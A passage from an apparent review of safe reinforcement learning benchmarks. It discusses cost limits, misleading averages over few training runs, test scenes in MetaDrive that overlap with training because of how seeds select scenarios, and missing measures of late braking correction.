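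The argument is strongest for hazards whose shape and motion are known once the sensors detect them. The sprinkler experiment supports it for such hazards, since A* beat the learned policy when speeds were constant. When speeds were random and there was little time to compute, the learned policy did better than the planner tested. Join and Fliess's controllers need little computation, but that comparison did not include them.

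### How benchmark scores mislead

A policy's score often depends on the chosen cost limit. Spoor and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed between limits of 10 and 25. In other cases the limit has almost no effect. Tetteh and Fleming trained a multiplier method with an image bonus in the simulated car race with barriers, using limits of 15, 25 and 35. The measured costs were 42.5, 40.7 and 46.5, all above the limit, and the return hardly changed. Two of the limits had only one training run each, but the results show why a policy should be judged by its measured cost rather than by the limit it was given.

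Reporting average return and average cost separately can make the less safe algorithm look better. Over the 18 Safety Gym tasks with hazards, Ray and colleagues found that CPO earned 78% of an unconstrained agent's return, while a multiplier method with the same trust region earned 33%. But CPO's cost above the limit was 59% of the unconstrained agent's, compared with 2% for the multiplier method. They therefore ranked any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it.

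These averages come from three training runs per task, which is common because training takes a lot of computing time. One run of the car race took Tetteh and Fleming about 22 hours on a graphics processor. It is hard to draw firm conclusions from three runs per method. There are 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With five runs against three, there are 56 ways and the probability falls to 1 in 56.

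Policies from different training runs can also differ greatly. Tetteh and Fleming call a cost above four times the limit a catastrophe. In heavy MetaDrive traffic, catastrophes occurred in 31% of test runs across their five policies but in 55% for one of them, so the average can understate the risk of deploying a single policy.

Eckel and colleagues point out that many benchmark studies compare only the average return and cost of the final policy. They measure consecutive unsafe steps, which reveals long violations that such averages hide. Tetteh and Fleming report the share of catastrophic runs, which reveals runs with a very high total cost. Neither measure shows whether the agent did anything useful. On unfamiliar versions of the race track, the ordinary multiplier method had catastrophes in only 2% of runs, compared with 8% for Tetteh and Fleming's system, but the cars using the multiplier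 method hardly moved.

### Held-out scenes that overlap with training

Tetteh and Fleming found that their MetaDrive tests reused scenes from training, so the tests could not measure how well the agent handles new scenes. They report that the simulator chooses a scenario by dividing the seed, a number the researcher supplies, by the number of available scenarios (100 by default) and taking the remainder. The seeds they had reserved for testing, 10,000 to 10,019, therefore selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set.

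With the default setting, both methods had catastrophes in about 40% of runs. When Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of scenarios to 10,000, their system had clearly fewer catastrophes than the ordinary multiplier method in medium traffic. They present this increase as the solution.

The larger pool of scenarios doesn't fully fix the problem. Under the stated formula, dividing 10,000 by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test seeds still select scenarios 0 to 19. The agent is less likely to have met those scenarios often in training, but it may have. Unless the software works differently from the description, the result in medium traffic is weaker evidence about unseen roads than it appears. Using separate ranges of scenarios for training and testing, and checking the scenario numbers actually used, would settle the question.

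Even a correct split of this kind tests only new arrangements of roads and traffic. All the scenarios come from the same generator, so a held-out road can have an unfamiliar junction but not a kind of hazard that the generator never produces.

### Measuring late correction

None of these scores reveals whether an agent corrected late. Suppose three cars approach a parked lorry at 10 m/s, and each stops just short of it. The early car brakes gently as soon as the lorry is visible at 40 m. The late car has the same view but waits until the lorry is 10 m away. The surprised car can't see the lorry until it is 10 m away, and then brakes at once:

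| Measurement | Early car | Late car | Surprised car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak braking | 1.25 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Jerk when braking starts | 12.5 m/s³ | 50 m/s³ | 50 m/s³ |
| Lead time before closest approach | 8 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Delay after the lorry becomes visible | 0 s | 3 s | 0 s |

The jerk figures assume each car reaches its braking rate within one 0.1 s step. Contact cost is the same for all three cars, and with discounting the late car gets a higher return than the early one because it covers the distance sooner. Peak braking, jerk and lead time distinguish the early car from the other two, but only the delay distinguishes the late car from the surprised one.

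If the hazard or the rules change during a run, the timing of violations also matters. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps has 20 unsafe steps, all in the 50 steps after the change. Its total cost of 20 is within the usual limit of 25, but the agent was unsafe for 40% of those 50 steps.

Some individual studies have taken such measurements. Vats and colleagues recorded lead time and jerk for their robot arm, and Tomashevskiy counted violations shortly after a change of traffic conditions. The standard scores of the benchmarks are much coarser:

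| Benchmark or test | Main scores | Measures of late correction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Return, cost, cost rate | None |
| GUARD | Return, cost, cost rate | None |
| HASARD | Return, cost | None |
| Sprinkler field | Success, path length, decision time | None |
| SRMPC motorway test | Return, failures, steps survived, speed | None |

Iceland and colleagues recommend also measuring near misses and accumulated exposure to risk, and testing with different obstacles. Counting near misses would help identify cars that barely stop in time, though a low count could also mean that the agent avoids the task.

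Researchers could calculate some of the missing measures from data the simulators already produce. Safety Gym's robots have an accelerometer and a speed sensor by default, which is enough to calculate peak braking and jerk. To measure the delay, they could start timing when a hazard on the robot's course comes within lidar range. In HASARD's lava task, the platforms change at set intervals, so counting the steps on lava after each change would show how quickly the agent adapts.
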